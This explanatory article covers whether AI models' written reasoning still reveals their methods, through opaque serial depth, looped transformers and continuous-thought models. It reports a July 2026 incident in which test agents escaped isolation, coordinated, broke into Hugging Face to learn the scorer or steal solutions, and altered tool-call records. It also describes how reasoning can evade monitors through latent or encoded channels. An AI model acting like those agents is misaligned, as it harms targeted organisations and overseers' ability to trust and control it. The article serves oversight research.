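# Latent and encoded reasoning: judging whether a model's written reasoning still shows its methods

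## What a written reasoning trace shows, and four ways a method can leave it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers now train these models to write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action, and researchers call that text the chain of thought. The trace is the whole written record of a run that an operator can read: the chain of thought, the commands the model sends to other software (its tool calls), and its final output. Operators read traces to learn how a model went about a task, and they can rely on a trace more when more of the model's work goes through the text.

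### How a transformer computes, and why writing helps

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a vector for each one, which is a list of usually thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector at every position, using what the layer below produced at that position and the positions before it. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" may differ depending on whether the preceding words are about a river or a loan. At the top of the stack, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. A single run from the input to the prediction of the next token is called a forward pass. To continue the text, the software appends the chosen token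 to the input and starts another pass.

In a single pass through a model with L layers, a chain of dependent steps can run through at most L layers. A longer prompt does not raise this limit, because information within a pass moves only up the layers and forward along the text. Writing a token does allow a longer chain, because the token enters the next pass at the first layer and can go through all L layers again. With n written tokens before the answer, the longest chain grows from L to about (n + 1) × L layers. For a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens, that is about 100,000 layers in sequence instead of 100.

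Some problems need the longer chain. One example is squaring a large number, keeping the remainder after dividing by another large number, and repeating this with each new remainder for 500 rounds. Nobody knows a shortcut that works without the divisor's factors, so each round has to wait for the one before. A 100-layer model could not finish in one pass even if it completed a full round per layer. If it writes down each remainder, it needs to do only a small part of the work at a time.

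*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, starts from the consequence for oversight. Written text is the only channel that carries information from later layers back to earlier ones, so a sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning has to go through it. But each layer in a later pass can also read the vectors that the layer below it left at earlier positions, and someone who reads only the words can't see those vectors.

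### Seeing a method and predicting one

A model's method is the set of facts, intermediate results, subgoals and steps it uses to reach an output. Two models can produce the same correct repair to a program by different methods, for example if one traces the fault and the other copies the repair from the project's version history.

An operator may need to see the method a model used in a particular run to explain an incident, stop a run that is going wrong, or discard a test score that came from a shortcut. An operator may also want to predict the method the model will use on a new task, because decisions about release and permissions depend on that prediction. Knowing which methods the model used in past runs is not always enough to predict this.

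An incident in July 2026 shows both. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's early account, relayed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark.

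OpenAI then let in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for six days in all. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They used an AI model to tag the reasons, sometimes several per agent, that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Information about the automated scorer, or access to it, came up for 97 of the 100, task solutions or other agents' transcripts for 89, shared infrastructure or credentials for 66, and helping peers for 21. Understanding the scorer was the primary motive in about 60% of cases, and obtaining solutions and transcripts in about 30%. The early account therefore identified real motives but probably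 had their order of importance wrong. OpenAI's technical report, published the same month, still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

The chains of thought also show why the agents kept working for days after they could compute the expected answer to any task. They had reached that point within hours and, as the investigators understand it, could have submitted the answers for a perfect score. They continued because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and check how they had got the answers, but OpenAI ran no such check. Someone with only the list of commands would have had to guess at this mistaken expectation.

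This evidence has weak points. The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind around 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they had no time to check the motive tags carefully. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning, which leaves outsiders little to check. The investigators were also unsure what some phrases meant, and they marked these. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* judged that such traces are getting harder for people to read but remain reasonably legible for now.

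On prediction the investigation had much less to offer, by design. Its agreed scope left out whether the agents would have done worse things under other circumstances, and the investigators could not run the internal research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had locked it away. What OpenAI measured afterwards suggests that circumstances matter a great deal:

- No model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. That 22% of the tasks supplied 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board.
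- Agents with a larger allowance of reasoning were more likely to take part.
- In a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold once the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of the ChatGPT product.

These are the company's own figures, and it describes some of them as preliminary. If they are roughly right, a trace from the bare research setting would have been a poor predictor of the product's behavior, and a trace from the product would have given little warning of what happened in July. Traces can still help with prediction indirectly, by suggesting a hypothesis that someone can test under new conditions, such as that an agent given an impossible task looks for a way around it. They also show trends. When OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from earlier training, it found that agents in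 one of the runs behind the research model had probed infrastructure outside their tasks increasingly often as training went on.

OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring of chains of thought would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The company expanded that monitoring after the event, so the claim is weak evidence about the next incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that finding a problem in one transcript is different from raising an alarm across millions of them. He has a point, because the reasoning was there to read all along, yet OpenAI didn't notice the activity that led it to the attack until July 19, six days after the break-in ended. But his objection is about who reads the text and how fast, which is a separate question from whether the text contains the method at all. If the method is missing, more monitoring staff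 can't make up for it.

### Two reasons to expect the method in the text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace should be informative. The first, necessity, is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing, for the architectural reason above, so on those tasks the text must contain information the model uses. If the gravest harms require long planning, a model cannot plan them without writing something down.

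Even when a model needs to write out reasoning to complete a task, only some of its reasoning has to appear in the text, and the part an operator most wants to see may be missing. Some harmful acts also take little reasoning. An agent with wide permissions can delete a database with one command. Finally, the model's need to write shows only that the tokens carry information. People can understand them because models learn from an enormous body of human writing and by default use words much as people do.

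The other reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. This is partly due to training. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final result and not the chain of thought, so training puts less pressure on the chain of thought to look acceptable than on the answer. The Hugging Face transcripts are consistent with this. Agents wrote openly that the attack was outside what their task allowed. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered tool-call records in small and obvious tests, but Wijk and colleagues saw no interest among the agents in altering their reasoning. They suggest this may be because OpenAI avoids training on chains of thought, though they are not sure.

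A model's propensity to write out its reasoning is a more fragile basis for monitoring than its need to do so. A model might skip steps if it is penalised for length, or write differently if it has information about being monitored. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues could not say how much each contributed to the success of reading chains of thought. Both probably shaped what the agents wrote in the July incident. The agents could hardly have carried out an intrusion over several days without written working, but the work did not require them to note that it was unauthorised. Those remarks, which they wrote only out of habit, are some of the most useful evidence in the record.

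### Four routes out of the text

Latent reasoning means intermediate steps that a network carries in its internal vectors and never writes as text. Engineers can design a model to reason this way by feeding a vector back to it as its next input in place of a word, or by having it run the same layers several times before it emits a token. The press often calls the recurrent form "neuralese". These designs directly weaken the necessity of written reasoning, since a model no longer has to put long reasoning into words. They are no longer confined to research papers, if a press report of September 2026 is correct. Hashim (2026) recounts in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that *The Information* cited an anonymous source who said OpenAI's model Astra repeats layers in this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it, and replied that the depth of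 Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

An ordinary transformer can also work out several steps inside one forward pass, for instance by finding a fact and using it to look up another before it emits a token. The limit set by its L layers stays the same, but as models improve, they can do more tasks within it. For those tasks, written steps are no longer necessary, and they appear only if the model has a propensity to write them out.

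Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from one to fifty, are unrelated to the task, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute. A fixed row of dots carries no intermediate results back to the first layer, so it allows more parallel computation without adding sequential steps. For tasks that need only that extra parallel computation, this weakens the claim that a model must write out its reasoning, because the model still has to produce tokens but a reader learns nothing from them.

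Finally, a model may write text that it can use but a reader cannot follow. Researchers call this encoded reasoning, and they call it steganographic when the text reads as ordinary writing about something else. Necessity still holds, because the steps still go through the tokens. Encoded reasoning undermines propensity, because the model drops the habit of using words in their usual sense.

All four differ from an unfaithful trace, which gives a plausible reason that was not the real one. Suppose a multiple-choice chemistry question includes a note hinting at answer B. The model picks B and writes two plausible paragraphs of chemistry that never mention the note, but it picks D when the note is removed. The paragraphs are readable and mean what they appear to mean, but they don't explain why the model chose B. The hint must have had its effect somewhere, most likely inside a forward pass,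 so an unfaithful trace often goes along with some unwritten computation. Still, a model could do all its work in vectors and then write an honest summary of it, and a model with very little ability to reason without words can give a false reason for an easy choice. Korbak and colleagues point out that the usual tests of faithfulness do not separate necessity from propensity and mostly use simple questions. A bad result on such a test is a reason to distrust the explanation, but it does not show which route the method took.

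### The order of the checks

When the text is missing or doubtful, researchers examine the model's internal vectors, mostly with three tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from these vectors, such as whether a statement is true. The logit lens translates a vector into the words it is closest to predicting. In activation patching, researchers copy a vector from one place or run into another and check whether the output changes.

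It makes sense to start with a model's architecture, which takes no experiment if the developer will describe it. The architecture determines opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation the model can perform without passing through something a person can read. If the model can pass vectors to itself, the next step is to examine what those vectors carry. Behavioural tests come after that and apply to any model. They check how much the model can work out when it must answer at once, whether meaningless tokens improve its answers, and whether its written reasoning still helps the model reach its answer after someone paraphrases it. Probes, the logit lens and patching follow where those tests leave doubt. Monitorability scores then rate the trace as a whole by how well a reader can use it to detect or predict a stated property of the model's behaviour. The last question is what developers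 should disclose about the architecture and the test results. Korbak and colleagues have asked them to publish monitorability scores and weigh them before deployment.

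## Finding how much computation the architecture can do between readable points

Opaque serial depth depends on a network's architecture, not on what the network has learned, so anyone who knows the architecture can calculate it before training. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) at Google DeepMind formally defined it in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* and released software that calculates it.

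### Counting in layers

An ordinary transformer with 120 layers has a depth of 120, however long its prompt is. This is because layers read from other positions in the text through attention, and layer 50 can read only layer 49's output at those positions. Every step to a later position is therefore also a step up a layer, and the count restarts only when the model writes a token.

Older recurrent networks lack this limit. A recurrent layer passes its state to the same layer at the next position, so a path can move along the text without moving up to a higher layer. With 120 such layers and 10,000 tokens, the longest path has about 10,120 steps.

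In an example of looping from the blog Astral Codex Ten, a model has four layers and runs the middle two three times before the last. The layers run in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the computation is eight layers deep, although the model stores weights (the learned numbers that determine what a layer does) for only four.

Now suppose the 120-layer model feeds the vector from its top layer back into its first layer in place of a token. Researchers call such a vector a continuous thought. If the model makes ten passes this way before it writes a token, it produces nothing readable between passes, so its opaque depth is 10 × 120 = 1,200. The ordinary version of the model could also run 1,200 layers in sequence, but it would have to write nine tokens along the way, so its opaque depth would stay at 120.

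### Turning layers into a figure

Layers are a rough unit because engineers disagree on what counts as one, and some kinds do far more work in sequence than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. They divide the network into elementary operations, or gates, that each take at most two numbers, and count the gates on the longest path from one readable point to the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, multiplying four inputs by their weights takes one step, and adding the four products takes two more, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

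The paper's first example is a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and then sets negative results to zero, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four products and sets negative results to zero, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. The output multiplies and adds, which takes 3 steps, so the total depth is 9.

The same network can have many equivalent circuits, so the definition takes the shallowest one of reasonable size:

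Depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

where the size of C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters (the network's learned numbers). Without the size limit, a circuit could look up every possible answer in an astronomically large table, and a long computation would seem shallow. The opaque serial depth of a whole system is the largest such value over all its readable points. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound.

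Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. Twenty-two of them attend only to the most recent 512 tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to the whole context of T tokens and have a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ T each. Turning tokens into vectors adds 19, and the steps from the last layer to the prediction add 29. The total is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, or 4,490 at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens. In this finer unit, a longer context adds a little depth because attention has more contributions to add up. Each doubling of the context adds 8. The largest model in the family, Gemma 3 27B, has 62 layers and a depth of 11,662.

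In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a Redwood Research paper, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) get 1,954 for the same Gemma 3 1B. They count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one gate, so a single gate can cover several simple operations. Google DeepMind's automatic calculator gives 5,728 because it misses simplifications that a person would spot. All three figures are valid upper bounds under their own rules, but a figure is nearly useless without the method used to get it. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

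They also give an approximation for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with each logarithm rounded up

For a model with 120 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and a context of a million tokens, the depth is 120 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 11,160. If the model fed its final vector back for ten passes, the depth would be 111,600. By their count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

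This quantity matters in theory because complexity theorists widely believe that some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time have no shallow circuit of reasonable size. One such problem is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions when the outcomes are partly random. But these results describe how the required depth grows as problems get larger, so an operator can't use them to work out which plans would fit into 120 layers.

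### What counts as a readable point

The calculation depends heavily on which points count as readable, and no formal rule settles that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what passes through the point, or whether training gave the model a reason to use ordinary human meanings there. Sheffield and colleagues turn the second idea into a rule. A point qualifies if the model first learned what to output there from human-made material, if virtually all the possible outputs there come from that material's vocabulary, and if nobody has since modified the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data.

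The rule is deliberately permissive so that people can apply it before training starts. If later training turns the chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable and the depth does not change, so a low depth is not evidence against encoded reasoning.

For some designs, the two papers give very different answers. In one proposal, a model passes on a weighted blend of several candidate tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would treat the blend as readable, since it consists of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the human text the model learned from contained no such blends. If a 120-layer model takes 1,000 of these steps, its depth is 120 layers on the first view and 120,000 on the second.

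Text diffusion models draft a whole passage and then revise it many times. Both papers count the drafts as readable if nothing else carries over from one revision to the next. Google's DiffusionGemma also carries over vectors, so Sheffield and colleagues class it as deep.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it emits a token. In a common layout, a few opening layers process the input, a middle block runs repeatedly, and a few closing layers produce the prediction. Each repetition uses the same weights but starts from the vectors the previous one produced. Other designs loop the entire stack. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model released in July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44.

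Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, explains that a model that runs 22 layers twice needs about half the memory for layer weights that a 44-layer model does. It does not save arithmetic, because each of the 44 steps takes as much work as a separate layer would. Training doesn't save computation either, since the correction signal has to travel back through every repetition. Kahn (2026) reports in a news article, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but he does not name the studies. That figure is hard to accept because, although a small looped model may match a larger ordinary one on some tasks, every loop adds computation.

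The number of loops can be fixed, as in Nanbeige, or vary from token to token. In the Universal Transformer (2018), a small trained function outputs a probability of stopping after each loop. The model adds up these probabilities and stops working on a position when the total passes a threshold or the number of loops reaches a set maximum. Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) uses a trained router, which in one version assigns each token one, two or three passes at the start, and in the other selects which tokens continue at each pass. The depth calculation should use the maximum number of loops, because a model that usually stops after two can still use ten on a token that requires them.

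*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes Huginn, the best-known deep example. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters in eight stored layers: two opening layers, a block of four that loops, and two closing layers. The number of loops varied at random during training around an average of 32, which gives 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence. Because it was trained with many different loop counts, users could later run it with 64 loops, or 260 layers. Its scores on reasoning tests kept improving with more loops, in some cases until it used about as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

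ByteDance's Ouro models loop less. The version with 2.6 billion parameters runs 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192 layers. It has a trained exit gate that picks which pass supplies the output, but Raschka found that the released software computes all four passes first, so the gate saves no computation. Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced Ouro in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* and report that it matches ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks.

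The larger models of 2026 loop even less. Loopie, which *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the most powerful open-source looped transformer so far, runs its layers twice. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many alternative sub-networks and each token uses only a few of them. Of its 20 billion parameters, 2 billion are active for any one token. Nanbeige's developers also settled on two passes, because more passes brought small gains and made training slower and less stable. Some small-scale experiments use more passes. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) takes a ten-layer model up to a depth of 60.

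### Why a repeated layer is worth less than a new one

Adding a new layer gives a model more weights, which can store more facts and more kinds of operation, while repeating a layer only applies the same weights again. Gao and colleagues say that, with N times the training compute, making a model N times larger usually works better than looping it N times. They claim that Loopie overcomes this and clearly outperforms ordinary models trained with the same compute, but the comparison is their own and covers two loops.

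The gain from looping depends on the task. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters to an ordinary model with 2.9 billion and the same training budget. With four or five loops, the small model matched the large one on reasoning tests, including school mathematics, but its overall score was lower. Going from one loop to five raised its overall score from 36.6 to 46.9. Zhu and colleagues found something similar with Ouro, and attribute its advantage to better use of knowledge rather than more stored knowledge. Astral Codex Ten estimates that doubling the depth by looping brings about an eighth of the gain from doubling the number of real layers, but those numbers are an AI model's guess.

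So two models with the same depth can differ a good deal in what they can do without writing out their reasoning, and the looped one will often be weaker. This should reassure an overseer only a little, because looped models do best on reasoning, which is what the overseer wants to see written out.

Looping also makes depth easier to change. An ordinary model's depth is fixed when its developer designs it, but a looped model that has learned to use many loops can be run with few now and more later. Anyone assessing a looped model should therefore find out how many loops it was trained with as well as how many it uses now.

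The key-value cache, where transformers keep vectors from earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, also needs checking. In Nanbeige, each of the two passes has its own cache. The first pass at a new token reads only what the first pass stored at earlier tokens, so the depth stays at 44. Geiping and colleagues also describe a variant in which loops share a cache. The first loop at a new token can then read what a later loop stored at the previous token, and Sheffield and colleagues point out that this makes depth grow with the number of tokens. In a model shaped like Nanbeige, each further token could add some 22 layers to the path, and 1,000 tokens would take it past 20,000, even though no single token got more than two passes. Sharing also saves memory. Nanbeige's developers tried a form of sharing that halved the size of the cache, but the model did worse, and they released the version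 with separate caches.

### The dispute over Astra

*The Information* reported on September 1, 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, that the model repeats layers, a design also known as recurrent depth. Hashim relates that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack and a co-author of Redwood's paper on depth, said that if the report was right, this was possibly "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied with a string of expletives. Kahn quotes Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, who thought the company seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines.

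Jakub Pachocki answered that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which shifted the argument to the precedent Astra might set. Kokotajlo replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Several experts Kahn consulted were also less worried about Astra itself than about what its design would make normal.

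OpenAI has not formally confirmed that Astra loops. Kahn reports it as fact and writes that OpenAI researchers said they limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but notes that Pachocki's words would also fit a model with a larger number of ordinary layers. The distinction hardly matters for opaque depth, because 60 layers run twice allow as many sequential steps as 120 layers run once. Raschka also says that looping does not by itself suppress a chain of thought. Extra passes may let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but making the model larger may do the same.

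OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, but if it is 120, as Astral Codex Ten assumes, and Pachocki's statement is accurate, Astra runs at most 240 layers between tokens. A chain of reasoning 100,000 layers long would then require Astra to write at least 416 tokens, compared with at least 833 for GPT-4. That would rule out the scenario behind the strongest reactions, in which a model works through long plans without writing anything. Astra might still be able to do many short pieces of reasoning without writing them down, where earlier models had to write them.

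GPT-4 is also an odd baseline, because an operator who has learned to read one model's traces wants to know how its successor differs. Sheffield and colleagues find it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as the model it replaced. Still, a doubling since GPT-4 would not be extraordinary. They estimate that ordinary scaling would double depth every three to four years, and Astra came three and a half years after GPT-4. But they extrapolated that estimate from how depth has grown with model size, and the depth of most open models has barely changed since 2023.

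Outsiders can check very little of this. OpenAI has published neither depth, and Pachocki did not say whether he was counting layers or gates, or whether Astra trained with more loops than it now uses. He also did not say whether the figure covers one token or a whole run, which would settle the question if loops share a cache. He promised more detail about the architecture later, and he expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor for reasons that do not depend on architecture. Outsiders cannot calculate anything from his statement yet, but it deserves some weight because a named chief scientist made a numerical claim that a later disclosure could contradict.

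The depths of other developers' closed models are also unclear. Google DeepMind's paper gives depths for the open Gemma models but not for Gemini, the company's flagship. Sheffield and colleagues treat the depths of all closed models, including Anthropic's Claude, as unknown, though they would be surprised if any exceeded twice the 17,000 they found among open models. Astral Codex Ten remarks that Anthropic could have built an ordinary transformer with 180 layers without drawing complaints.

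### Where the figure misleads

A model's depth limits how long a chain of unwritten reasoning can be, but it doesn't show how close the model comes to that limit. Gemma 3 27B is 2.6 times as deep as Gemma 3 1B by Google DeepMind's count, but that doesn't mean it does 2.6 times as much unwritten reasoning.

Some of the counted depth cannot hold any reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks among the deepest open models because each of its 61 layers performs two long normalisation procedures, which repeatedly rescale a table of only 16 numbers and use no learned weights. Each procedure adds about 100 to the depth, or about 12,200 in total. Sheffield and colleagues regard counting these procedures as a flaw in their definition of depth. Without them, the longest path is 25% shorter.

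Depth can also lead to the opposite error, underestimating what a model can compute, which is more serious for an overseer. This is because depth barely reflects how much a model does in parallel. In the approximate formula, doubling the width of the vectors roughly quadruples the number of weights in each layer but adds only 4 to each layer's depth, or about 4% for the 120-layer example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their calculator on a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active, and got a depth of 4,096. Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters, scored 11,268. The larger design has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, so the result makes sense as a measure of sequential computation, but it doesn't mean the larger design can work out less in one pass.

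The figure does not measure learned skill either. Training can teach a model to do in one forward pass what it used to write out over several steps, without changing its depth. A shallow model can also learn from the outputs of a deeper one. Sheffield and colleagues worry that it could gain abilities this way that it would not have developed by itself, such as hiding information in its chain of thought. They ask developers to disclose when they train a model on the outputs of a much deeper one.

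### Vectors passed between agents

When several agents work together, the amount of computation they can do between readable points depends on the form of their messages. The agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote to each other in text, which resets the count just as a written token does. The whole group therefore had the depth of one forward pass, and investigators could read what the agents told each other.

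If agents hand each other vectors instead, their depths can add up. Ten 120-layer agents that each pass their final vector to the next have a combined depth of 1,200. Depth can also add up across sessions if an agent saves vectors to a permanent memory, reads them back later, works on them further and saves them again. The length of this chain no longer depends on the size of the network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that nobody could then state a limit on depth from the architecture alone.

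Depth doesn't warn of unwritten reasoning when agents work in parallel and pool their results. Suppose 100 copies of a 120-layer model each study a different part of a large program, and another copy receives all their key-value caches. Its layer 50 reads what layer 49 produced in the other copies, just as it does for earlier text of its own. The longest path is still 120 layers, so the depth is the same as for a single model, even though the last copy has received the work of 100 others without any message that a person could read. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) acknowledges this gap and proposes that developers state separately whether agents communicate in vectors, share memories stored as vectors, or receive parts of each other's caches.

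For such cases, Sheffield and colleagues suggest also measuring the total computation in any group of models connected by something other than readable text. For the 101 copies above, the total would be about a hundred times the figure for one. This measure is coarse for a single model, since one forward pass over a long context already involves an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the total rises with every increase in model size. They would use it mainly to catch the very large jump when a developer connects many agents in this way. They expect deeply recurrent models to take a lot of research to build, but making those models exchange vectors may then be very easy, so the jump could come quickly.

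## Examining models that pass vectors to themselves instead of words

Opaque depth limits how long a model's unwritten reasoning can run. Researchers can separately test whether a model that feeds vectors back to itself does any reasoning in them, because several teams have built small models of this kind. Most descend from Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a method that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024).

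### How Coconut works

After the last layer, an ordinary model has a vector h for the current position. A table of learned weights, W, and a function called softmax convert h into a probability for each token, and the input vector of the token that the software picks, e(x), goes into the next pass. Coconut skips the choice of token and uses h itself as the next input:

text: next input = e(xₜ₊₁), with xₜ₊₁ chosen from softmax(W hₜ)

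continuous thought: next input = hₜ

A special marker after the question switches the model to continuous thoughts, and a second marker switches it back to text. Most of the experiments used a fixed number of thoughts, usually six.

Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages. In one problem from their arithmetic data, John lets his grass grow from 2 inches to 4 at half an inch a month, then pays $100 to have it cut, and the model must work out how much he pays per year. The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. The model first learns to write all four. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace the first step and the model writes the other three. Then four thoughts replace the first two steps, and six replace the first three. In the last stage, the model still has six thoughts but writes only the answer.

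The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, counts only the text that remains after vectors replace some of the written steps. A vector has to help the model predict the text that follows, but it doesn't have to reproduce the step it replaced or match any step a person would write.

The team used GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and three sets of questions. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems in words. ProntoQA and ProsQA describe invented categories ("every shumpus is a rempus") and ask what follows. ProsQA is the harder of the two, because the model has to find a path through many branching statements to decide which of two categories someone belongs to. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

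| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's stages, with a fixed pause token in place of each vector | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports a rerun of Coconut with scores within a point of these. Coconut did worse than written reasoning on arithmetic and far better on the logical search task.

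Hao and colleagues proposed that one vector can hold several candidate paths, which would explain the second result. They stopped the model after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words, and recorded how likely it was to name each category next. In one example, the most likely category after the first thought had a probability of only 0.33. After the second thought, a category on a different branch had a probability of 0.87. They compared this to breadth-first search, which explores all branches one step at a time, whereas a model that writes has to commit to one branch with each word.

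### What supervises the vectors

The simplest training method uses only final answers and lets the model find useful vectors by itself. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tried this with GPT-2 on arithmetic and got no improvement over a model that answers immediately, which scored 18.7%. The correction signal from the answer mainly reached the first vector and faded at later ones. The vectors also drifted away from the region where the model represents written reasoning. Later designs therefore add other training targets for the vectors, and differ mostly in what those targets are.

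CODI, by Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), uses the model's own internal state after it has read a written solution. One network plays two parts. As teacher, it processes the question and the written steps. As student, it processes the question and produces six continuous thoughts. Both then reach the words "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's vector at the colon towards the teacher's, at every layer. The total loss is a weighted sum:

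loss = α × teacher's text loss + β × student's answer loss + γ × distance between the two vectors at the colon

CODI's designers left the last step out of the teacher's written solution. Otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and its vector would carry less of the reasoning. With GPT-2, CODI reached 43.7% on GSM8K, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning. The loss constrains the student's state at the end of its reasoning but only weakly constrains the six vectors that lead to it.

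Other designs supervise each vector. During training, SIM-CoT (2025) adds a second network that must reconstruct each written step from its matching vector. CoLaR (2025) trains each vector to match the average of several consecutive tokens' vectors. *AURAL* (2026) pools the vectors of written reasoning in a similar way for models that process speech. In *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), a separate encoder compresses a whole written solution into target vectors, and a looped transformer learns to produce them all at once.

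*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) presents LOTUS, the method that ties the vectors to text most directly. LOTUS sets aside 150 positions after the question, 25 for each of up to six written steps, and refines them together over six loops. Each position must then predict its own token of the written solution through the model's ordinary output layer. On a 3-billion-parameter model, LOTUS scored 70.0% on GSM8K, against 71.5% for written reasoning and 60.8% for CODI.

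Chen and colleagues compared two of these signals directly. Matching each vector to an average of the step's tokens gave 23.2% and reconstructing the step gave 34.9%, compared with 31.2% for Coconut-style stages alone. They argue that averaging loses much of the step's content, and that a vector can be numerically close to the target but point in an unhelpful direction.

### How much a vector can carry

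A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can nominally hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. By that count, one continuous thought could carry as much information as about 3,900 tokens. The comparison applies only to the route from the top layer back to the first, because layers in any transformer already read vectors from earlier positions.

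Chen and colleagues put upper bounds on both channels:

through text: N × log₂ |V| bits

through vectors: T × g × d × B bits

Here N is the number of tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. T is the number of reasoning steps, g the number of vectors per step, d the number of values in each vector, and B the number of reliable bits per value. The nominal figure sets B at 16, but B counts only differences that survive noise and rounding and that a reader of the vector could recover. Chen and colleagues do not estimate B. If it were 0.1, a vector of 4,096 values would carry about 410 bits, about as much as 25 tokens. Even the reliable bits may not help with the task, since a vector can also hold noise and accidental correlations. The figure for text is also too high, because grammar and context make many words easy to predict.

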